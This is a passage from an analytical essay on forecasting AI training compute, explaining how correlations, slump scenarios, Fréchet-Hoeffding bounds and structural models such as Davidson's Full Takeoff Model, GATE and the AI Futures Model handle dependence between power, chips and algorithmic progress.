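| US power for AI | Lower, after a delay | Unchanged at first | Lower | Little direct change |
| Run length | Probably longer | Longer | Longer | Shorter as chips improve |
| Algorithmic progress | Slower | Slower | Slower | Possibly faster |

Financing and regulation could also become obstacles for the industry at the same time. Krugman expects public hostility to AI to coincide with the shortage of money. If he is right, a forecaster who treated the two as independent would underestimate the probability of both occurring together.

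### A slump as a scenario

A forecaster can represent such an event explicitly. For each simulated future, the simulation first draws whether the event happens, using a probability the forecaster has chosen, and then draws the other inputs from distributions that suit that case. The overall forecast is a mixture of the two cases.

Suppose a slump halts growth from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. In the 2024 forecast's central path, US power for AI grows 47% a year, so four years without growth would leave it 4.7 times lower than it would otherwise be. Chip production growing at 60% a year would be 6.6 times lower. This example uses a round fivefold cut to both ceilings and a 20% probability of a slump, chosen only for illustration. Without a slump, the ceilings have their published ranges. Within each case, the correlation between the two ceilings is 0.2, from shared inputs alone.

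| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of reaching 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slump | 1.9e28 | 1.6e29 | 1.1e30 | 44% |
| Slump | 3.8e27 | 3.1e28 | 2.1e29 | 11% |
| Mixture, 20% slump | 1.2e28 | 1.2e29 | 9.0e29 | 37% |

The last entry is 0.8 × 44% + 0.2 × 11%. A reader who disagrees with the 20% slump probability can recalculate the entry without running the model, which would not be possible with a correlation coefficient. Each extra 10 percentage points of slump risk lowers the chance of reaching 2e29 by about 3 points.

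The slump also raises the overall correlation between the two ceilings from 0.2 to about 0.3, because it lowers both together. When one ceiling is below its 5th percentile, the other is below its own 17% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of these joint shortfalls occur in a slump. A Gaussian copula with the same overall correlation gives just over 14%. The difference is small because the slump's fivefold cut is smaller than the ordinary uncertainty about either ceiling. A rarer and deeper shock would produce a larger difference.

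This method risks double counting. If the published ranges already allow for a slump, adding another one makes the forecast too pessimistic. To avoid this, the forecaster should narrow the ranges for the no-slump case and remove whatever part of the assumed correlations represented investment booms and busts.

### When the sign changes

The supplies of chips and power both grow in a boom, but when the total budget is fixed, spending more on one leaves less for the other. When the power supply is fixed, chips beyond what it can support add nothing to the largest training run. These facts are compatible, because the boom and budget effects are about how the two supplies move together, and the power limit is about how much the run gains from more of one.

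It would therefore be a mistake to use the boom-time correlation in a study of a power shortage. To estimate the effect of another 50 million chips, a forecaster has to hold power at a stated level and recalculate the lower ceiling, which doesn't require the correlation.

If the correlation between two supplies changes with conditions, a single coefficient averages over those conditions. Suppose power and chips have a correlation of 0.7 in a boom, which covers 80% of futures, and −0.5 in the other 20%, when they compete for a fixed budget. The average is 0.46. In a Gaussian copula with that correlation, when one supply falls below its 1st percentile, the other does too 11% of the time. If the simulation instead draws the condition first and then uses the matching correlation, the figure is 21%.

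*Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) studies this effect in general. Mixtures of Gaussian copulas can approximate true tail dependence so closely that the difference hardly matters in practice, and the paper concludes that the Gaussian copula is more useful than its reputation suggests, provided that the correlation can vary. A forecaster can therefore get realistic joint extremes from Gaussian copulas, but has to specify a valid correlation matrix for each condition and judge how likely each condition is.

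### Bounds without a correlation

Sometimes nobody can defend any particular dependence. The separate distributions still limit the answer. If events A and B have probabilities a and b, the chance of both lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. The upper bound holds because the two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one event can't exceed 100%, so the events must overlap when a and b add up to more than that.

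A run of a given size is possible only if both ceilings exceed that size, so the bounds apply. With the published ranges, the power ceiling has a 50% chance of exceeding 2e29 FLOP and the chip ceiling has an 84% chance. The chance that both do is at least 50 + 84 − 100, or 34%, and at most 50%. If the forecaster assumes that the dependence is positive, meaning that high values coincide at least as often as they would by chance, the lower bound rises to 0.50 × 0.84, or 42%.

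| Target | Power ceiling exceeds it | Chip ceiling exceeds it | Both, any dependence | Both, positive dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e29 FLOP | 50% | 84% | 34% to 50% | 42% to 50% |
| 1e30 FLOP | 18% | 47% | 0% to 18% | 9% to 18% |

The range for 2e29 is narrow enough to be useful. With the current power estimate, no assumption about dependence could make such a run more likely than not. The range for 1e30 includes zero, so dependence matters much more there. Adding further requirements also lowers the minimum probability. The data ceiling has an 82% chance of exceeding 2e29, and including it lowers the minimum for 2e29 from 34% to 15%.

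Products and sums need a further step. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, describe a method called dependency bounds analysis, which finds the widest and narrowest results that any dependence could produce. Let X and Y be the logarithms of two inputs, so that their sum is the logarithm of the product. If X + Y exceeds x + y, then X must exceed x or Y must exceed y. Therefore

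P(X + Y > x + y) ≤ P(X > x) + P(Y > y)

This holds for every choice of x and y, but some choices give a tighter bound than others. For example, six years of data-centre power growth and the length of a training run have 80% intervals of 0.44 and 0.65 orders of magnitude. The tightest bound comes from a growth figure with a 3.8% chance of being exceeded and a run length with a 6.2% chance. The chance that at least one is exceeded is at most 10%, so the 90th percentile of the product can't be higher than the product of those two values, which is about five times the median. A similar argument gives the lower limit.

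| Assumption about power growth and run length | 90th percentile of the product, relative to its median if both are lognormal |
|---|---|
| Correlation of −1 | 1.3x |
| Independent | 2.5x |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 3.0x |
| Correlation of 1 | 3.5x |
| No assumption | 1.0x to 5.0x |

Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 would give a range of 1.3x to 3.5x and miss the possible results outside it. Ferson and colleagues warn against treating such an exercise as a full test of uncertainty about dependence. Even knowing the correlation can help little. In their example with two uniformly distributed inputs, the bounds in the tails were almost as wide with a known correlation of 0.5 as with no information about dependence, because many different patterns of dependence have that correlation.

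A high percentile of a sum can be even higher under other kinds of dependence than under perfect correlation. In an example from the aggregate manual, the 99th percentile of the sum of three skewed quantities is 242.5 when they always rise and fall together, but 352.8 when large values of one are paired with moderate values of the others.

The bounds are weak because it is hard to imagine a cause that would match long training runs with power growth in exactly the pattern that makes the 90th percentile as high as possible. A different pattern generally maximises the 95th percentile, so a forecaster can't read the bounds together as a single pessimistic or optimistic forecast.

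### How much detail is worth having

Ferson and colleagues want analysts to start with no assumption about dependence and narrow the bounds as evidence arrives, instead of starting from independence and adding correlations where someone objects. They regard a result too vague to support a decision as a good reason to collect more data. They also point out that a Monte Carlo program always uses one of the many dependence patterns that fit a correlation, usually without notifying the user.

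A compute forecast that starts from the bounds on dependence would often be unable to narrow them. Power and chip supply in 2030 will be observed only once, and no work before then will show how they behave together in the worst 1% of futures. Even financial data can leave tail dependence uncertain. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* finds that most pairs of currencies and major stocks are consistent with a Gaussian copula, but the tests can't rule out a Student copula, and the tail dependence that the Gaussian model would then miss can reach 0.6. Setting a Student copula's degrees of freedom to ν = 4 in a forecast of AI compute would add another guess to the forecast.

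Simple correlations also let readers see and dispute each assumption, and the test for an invalid matrix catches some contradictions. Ferson and colleagues acknowledge that statements about sign alone have no comparable check. The t and Gaussian copulas are similar in the middle of the distribution, according to *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012). An 80% interval depends mostly on that middle, so getting the sign of a correlation right should matter more than choosing between these copulas.

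Correlations are poorly suited to modeling the effects of a specific event. No correlation, whether 0.5 or a better-chosen number, can express the belief that a war would halt chip production while American power plants kept opening. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously has to add it as a separate scenario. The sampled correlations can then cover ordinary variation within each scenario, and the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds can show whether a conclusion such as "less likely than not" would still hold if the correlations were different.

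## Models that derive the dependence from equations

A forecaster who thinks that investment drives both power and chip production can build that relationship into the model instead of choosing a correlation. Each simulated future has its own level of investment, and the model calculates both supplies from it, so their correlation follows from the equations.

Suppose the logarithm of each supply in 2030 has one part that comes from investment and one part of its own:

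log chips = b_C × I + e_C

log power = b_P × I + e_P

Here I is how far investment departs from expectations, b_C and b_P measure how strongly each supply responds, and e_C and e_P cover everything else, such as packaging problems or slow permits. If I, e_C and e_P are independent with equal variances, and b_C and b_P are both 1, investment accounts for half the variance of each supply. The correlation between the two supplies is then 0.5, the value Epoch AI chose by judgement in 2024 for their growth.

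Unlike a chosen coefficient, the derived correlation changes with the circumstances. Over two years, new money hardly affects grid power, so b_P might be 0.2, which would lower the correlation to 0.14. If the standard deviation of investment doubles and both responses stay at 1, the correlation rises to 0.8. If the forecaster fixes the budget to study a power shortage, investment (I) is constant and the correlation is zero. But the forecaster has to estimate two responses and three variances instead of a single correlation.

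In the research model of Whitfill and colleagues, a small example of this approach, experiments drive algorithmic progress. In larger models, AI progress also affects investment, which in turn affects further progress.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The model follows the effective compute of the largest training run:

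effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

At each time step, the largest training run so far determines what share of tasks AI can perform. Once that share passes a threshold, investors "wake up" to AI's potential and several growth rates rise at once. On a logarithmic scale, growth in the inputs to hardware research rises from about 4% to 17% a year, and growth in labour for software research rises from 20% to 25%. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending on the largest run grows at a logarithmic rate of 97% a year (a factor of 2.6) while developers increase the run's share of the world's chips. After the run's share of chips reaches its cap, spending grows 22% a year (a factor of 1.25).

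More research leads to better chips and algorithms. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of operations per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. AI adds to both kinds of research by doing some of the tasks. If investment doubles the human input and automation doubles the effect of that input, total research input rises fourfold.

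AI also raises world output, part of which is spent on chips. If automation lifts economic growth from 3% to 5% a year, growth in chip spending also rises by two percentage points. Davidson calls this conservative, because more of AI's work would probably go towards making chips during a boom. The larger budget and better technology allow a bigger training run, so AI can perform more tasks in the next step.

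The wake-up date corresponds to I in the earlier example, but its effects arrive at different times. Operations per dollar depend on cumulative research, so a jump in annual research spending takes years to have much effect on them. If growth in annual research spending rises from 5% to 17%, Davidson's figures imply that a dollar buys only about 6% more operations after two years than it would have otherwise, but almost three times as many after eight. Spending on the largest run grows about sevenfold in the first two years. The equations therefore link chip spending to hardware efficiency weakly in a short forecast and strongly in a long one, without requiring a separate correlation for each horizon.

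### Inputs that limit one another

The model also has to specify what happens when one input grows much faster than another. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, which convert capital, labour and effective compute into economic output, hardware research and software research. They belong to a family called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. With two equally important inputs, X and Z, the formula is

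output = [0.5 × X^ρ + 0.5 × Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (unrelated to the correlation coefficient) controls how well one input can replace the other. Davidson's best guess for ρ between tasks is −0.5. At that value, if X and Z both start at 1, doubling X alone raises output by 37%, and even unlimited X can raise output to only four times its starting level.

As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a product, √(X × Z), and doubling X raises output by 41% however scarce Z is. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, output becomes the smaller of the two inputs, and neither can replace the other at all. Epoch AI's 2030 forecast corresponds to this second case, because it lets the lowest ceiling set the size of the training run.

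The Full Takeoff Model does not treat power and chips as separate inputs, and it has no input for data. Davidson based growth in chip spending on past semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build a chip factory and the wartime expansion of munitions production. A power shortage could be represented only as slower growth in that spending or a lower return on it. The model can therefore show how AI progress and total compute depend on each other, but not whether power or chips would run out first.

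### Correlated parameters in the Full Takeoff Model

Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In these simulations, AI that could automate all cognitive tasks arrives in 2029 at the 10th percentile, in 2043 at the median and in 2100 or later at the 90th. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how much compute such an AI would need. Davidson's median estimate of this requirement was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With a median of 1e31, the three dates become 2027, 2033 and 2054.

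These dates are now largely outdated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. Updating Davidson's model to reflect this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Errors in the same direction are what we would expect if progress in compute and algorithms shares a cause such as investment.

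Davidson did not rely on the equations alone for dependence. The simulations also draw the model's parameters with correlations between them, and he describes three as the most important:

| Parameters | Correlation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in different areas of AI | Strong | If spending grows quickly in one area, it probably does in others |
| Compute needed for AGI and the gap between 20% and 100% automation | Medium | If AGI needs a costly kind of training, simpler AI might automate 20% of tasks with far less compute |
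| Compute needed for AGI and growth of AI investment | Medium | If AGI needs less compute, investment starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

Users of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* set rank correlations in a spreadsheet, much as in the 2030 forecast. Davidson thought he had probably set the correlations too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common. But he drew each parameter only from the range between its "conservative" and "aggressive" values, which makes extremes too rare. In the code's instructions, the same two values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put one draw in ten outside the range.

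Discarding simulations that contradict present conditions creates a further dependence. Davidson redrew the parameters whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. The largest training run at the time had used 3e24 FLOP. If AGI needs 1e30 FLOP, the gap between the compute needed for 20% and 100% automation must be smaller than 5.5 orders of magnitude, or AI would already have reached 20%. If AGI needs 1e36 FLOP, a gap of seven orders of magnitude is possible. Removing the impossible pairs leaves the AGI requirement and the gap positively correlated, even if the forecaster drew them independently. Redrawing also reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

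When a forecast of training compute keeps only futures consistent with the current record, its inputs can become dependent on one another. If a forecaster knows a model's total FLOP but not its cluster size or run length, a larger cluster implies a shorter run. Those two inputs are then negatively correlated at the start of the forecast, whatever their relationship is later.

### Does feedback widen the range?

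Feedback can amplify differences between simulated futures. Suppose that 10% more effective compute brings in enough revenue for another 3%, which pays for another 0.9%, and so on. The original 10% difference grows to 10 / (1 − 0.3), or 14.3%. If the same response of 0.3 holds on a logarithmic scale, a range one order of magnitude wide becomes 1.43 orders wide. Scarcity can reduce differences, for example when a chip shortage raises prices and the higher prices lead to new factories. With a response of −0.3, the one-order range shrinks to 0.77 orders.

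The result is less clear for dates, because feedback also brings every date closer. Davidson compared the time from 20% to 100% automation with and without AI helping in research and production. The table gives the results in years under his middle assumption about how much compute AGI needs.

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3x |
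| Best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8x |
| Conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7x |
| Conservative ÷ aggressive | 68 | 52 | |

Feedback narrows the range from about 46 years to about 27, but raises the ratio of its longest to its shortest time from 52 to 68. For tasks in AI research alone, the ratio hardly changes, from 55 without feedback to 54 with it. These scenarios set all the varied parameters to their aggressive or conservative values together, as if they were perfectly correlated, so the ratios are much larger than the ratio of about 16 for the simulations' 80% interval, which ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

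A toy model in Davidson's summary helps separate the effect of feedback from uncertainty about its strength. Let x be the fraction of the gap still to cross. Without automation, AI progresses at a speed of 1, so the last 80% of the gap takes 0.8 units of time. With automation, the speed is 1/x, which rises as the gap closes, and the same distance takes 0.8² / 2, or 0.32 units. That is 2.5 times as fast, about the same speedup as in the full simulations.

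We can extend this by making the speed 1/x^k, where k is the strength of the feedback. The time becomes 0.8^(k+1) / (k + 1). If k is known, feedback shortens the time but doesn't widen its relative range. A threefold uncertainty in the initial speed still gives a threefold uncertainty in the time. But if k could be anywhere from 0 to 2, that uncertainty alone makes the time range from 0.8 down to 0.17, a factor of 4.7.

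### Chip factories in GATE

Davidson acknowledged that the Full Takeoff Model does not represent companies' incentives to invest and uses "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes at the wake-up point. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) represents the flow of money in more detail. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed it in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, thought it was better than earlier models at representing how AI automation generates revenue and how that revenue pays for new chip factories. Futures with more capable AI therefore tend to have more chips, without the modeler having to add a separate correlation between the two.

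Greenblatt criticized other links. He could not tell how GATE handled the possibility that AI would change how fast factories are built, and he thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. If AI could speed up construction, algorithmic progress would affect chip supply more strongly and sooner than it would through revenue alone.

Greenblatt also found that GATE does not divide compute between research experiments and other uses, although he thought experiments took more compute than either training or serving users. A model without that division cannot represent the trade-off between large training runs and experiments. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections. He was unsure whether changing GATE's parameters could address some of his objections.

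### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to do all of a leading developer's coding. It then projects how automated coding and research speed up algorithmic progress, which also depends on compute for experiments.

In the group's previous model, labour was the only input to algorithmic progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates how much each revision pushed back the forecast arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a developer's best programmers much faster and in many copies. With median parameters, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and adding compute for experiments accounts for about one year of that delay. This is one of the few published estimates of how much a forecast changes when it includes a dependence between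 compute and algorithms.

The new projection has compute and research staff growing more slowly, which accounts for another year. The post names chip production, investment, energy and recruiting as possible limits, but the model represents them through the projected growth of its inputs, without separate ceilings for power and chips. Slower growth in both compute and staff fits a loss of investor confidence better than a shortage of electricity.

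In this model, faster AI progress does not lead to more chips, because the model leaves out automated hardware research, automated chip production and growth in the wider economy. Eli Lifland, who helped develop it, used his judgement to raise the chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because of these omissions and partly because researchers could move to work that needs less compute.

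The model also assumes that progress in data is proportional to algorithmic progress. This amounts to a correlation of 1 on a logarithmic scale, far stronger than any in Epoch AI's table, so it excludes futures in which algorithms improve quickly while good training data runs short. Lifland thinks that data could be more or less of a bottleneck than this implies, and that modelling it would probably delay his forecast a little.

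Like Davidson, the group also correlates parameters directly. It links how fast AI improves at coding with how fast it improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Some other parameters affect progress both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. As a result, simulations in which it arrives early also tend to have rapid progress afterwards. Research speed accelerates at least as sharply as in the previous model's median case in 17% of all simulations, compared with 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

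Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's developers, is not sure that this relationship has the right sign. If the superhuman coder arrives late, AI developers will have accumulated far more chips by then, and the first methods to succeed may waste a lot of compute, leaving room for quick improvements. Both would speed up progress after a late arrival. A correlation derived from equations can therefore have the wrong sign if the equations leave out an important link.

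In January 2026, the group corrected an error, which moved its dates back slightly and slowed the forecast progress after the superhuman coder. Later that month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead discussed how their estimates had changed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The model's website now uses Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's, so its headline dates can change even though the equations stay the same.

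### Why the coefficients still need correlations

An equation specifies how one quantity responds to another, but the coefficient that sets the size of the response is usually uncertain, and several coefficients can depend on the same thing. The Full Takeoff Model has separate growth rates for hardware research, software research and chip spending after investors recognize AI's potential. All three depend on how much money investors are willing to risk. If the three rates are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of 0.8, the range for their sum is 1.6 times as wide as it would be if they were independent.

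The forecaster could instead add a variable for investors' appetite for risk and make all three rates depend on it. That would explain the correlation, but the new equations would have coefficients that might also share causes. At some point the forecaster has to stop adding causes and either choose correlations for the remaining parameters or assume they are independent.

Coefficients can also be correlated because forecasters estimate them from the same data. In Davidson's estimate of the returns to software research, for example, a higher estimate of past growth in research input means a lower estimate of the returns. He calculates that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms grew at a logarithmic rate of about 55% a year between 2012 and 2017. If research input grew 19% a year over the same period, each doubling of input doubled efficiency 2.9 times. If input grew 25% a year, the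 figure is 2.2.

If research input keeps growing at its past rate for five years, either matched pair gives efficiency growth of 55% a year, or about 16x in total. A simulation that draws the two estimates independently sometimes combines 2.2 with 19% and sometimes 2.9 with 25%, so its totals range from 8x to 38x. Assuming independence makes the range too wide here, although it makes the range too narrow for the three investment rates.

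### Getting the equation wrong

Clemen and Reilly note that the copula approach depends on experts being able to assess correlations reliably. A modeller who uses equations must instead judge which links between parameters to include, what form they take, how strong they are and how long they take to act. A mistake about the form of a link can have a larger effect than a mistake in any correlation.

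Davidson's report multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer argued that software should act as an exponent instead. The reviewer's example was a 2021 comparison in which transformers and the older LSTM networks were even at 3.5e18 FLOP, after which the transformer's advantage grew as compute to the power of 0.18. At that rate, the advantage would be about 10x at 1e24 FLOP and 33x at 1e27.

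An exponent makes algorithms more efficient in futures with more compute, a link that Davidson's product formula lacks. The reviewer calculated that increasing compute from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP would raise the transformer's advantage about 150-fold, and that three such breakthroughs in the future could together make the formula wrong by a factor of several million.

That figure depends on extending a trend across twelve orders of magnitude and on future breakthroughs also paying off more at larger scales. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the effect only when LSTMs are the baseline, and Davidson's later argument about scale-dependent methods also implies a much smaller error.

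The same reviewer suggested testing which parameters matter by calculating how each parameter, and each pair of parameters, correlates with the results across all the simulations. The published ranking instead changes one parameter at a time and holds the others at their best guesses, which can mislead if a parameter's effect depends on the others. For example, the effect of chip spending depends on other parameters when the largest run already uses most of the world's chips.

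A forecaster could use the same simulations to calculate the correlation between two of the model's intermediate quantities, such as chip spending and algorithmic efficiency in 2030. Experts could then compare the result with their own estimates. If the simulated correlation were 0.9 and most experts expected 0.5, either the equations would be missing some independent source of variation or the experts would be underestimating how closely the two quantities are related.
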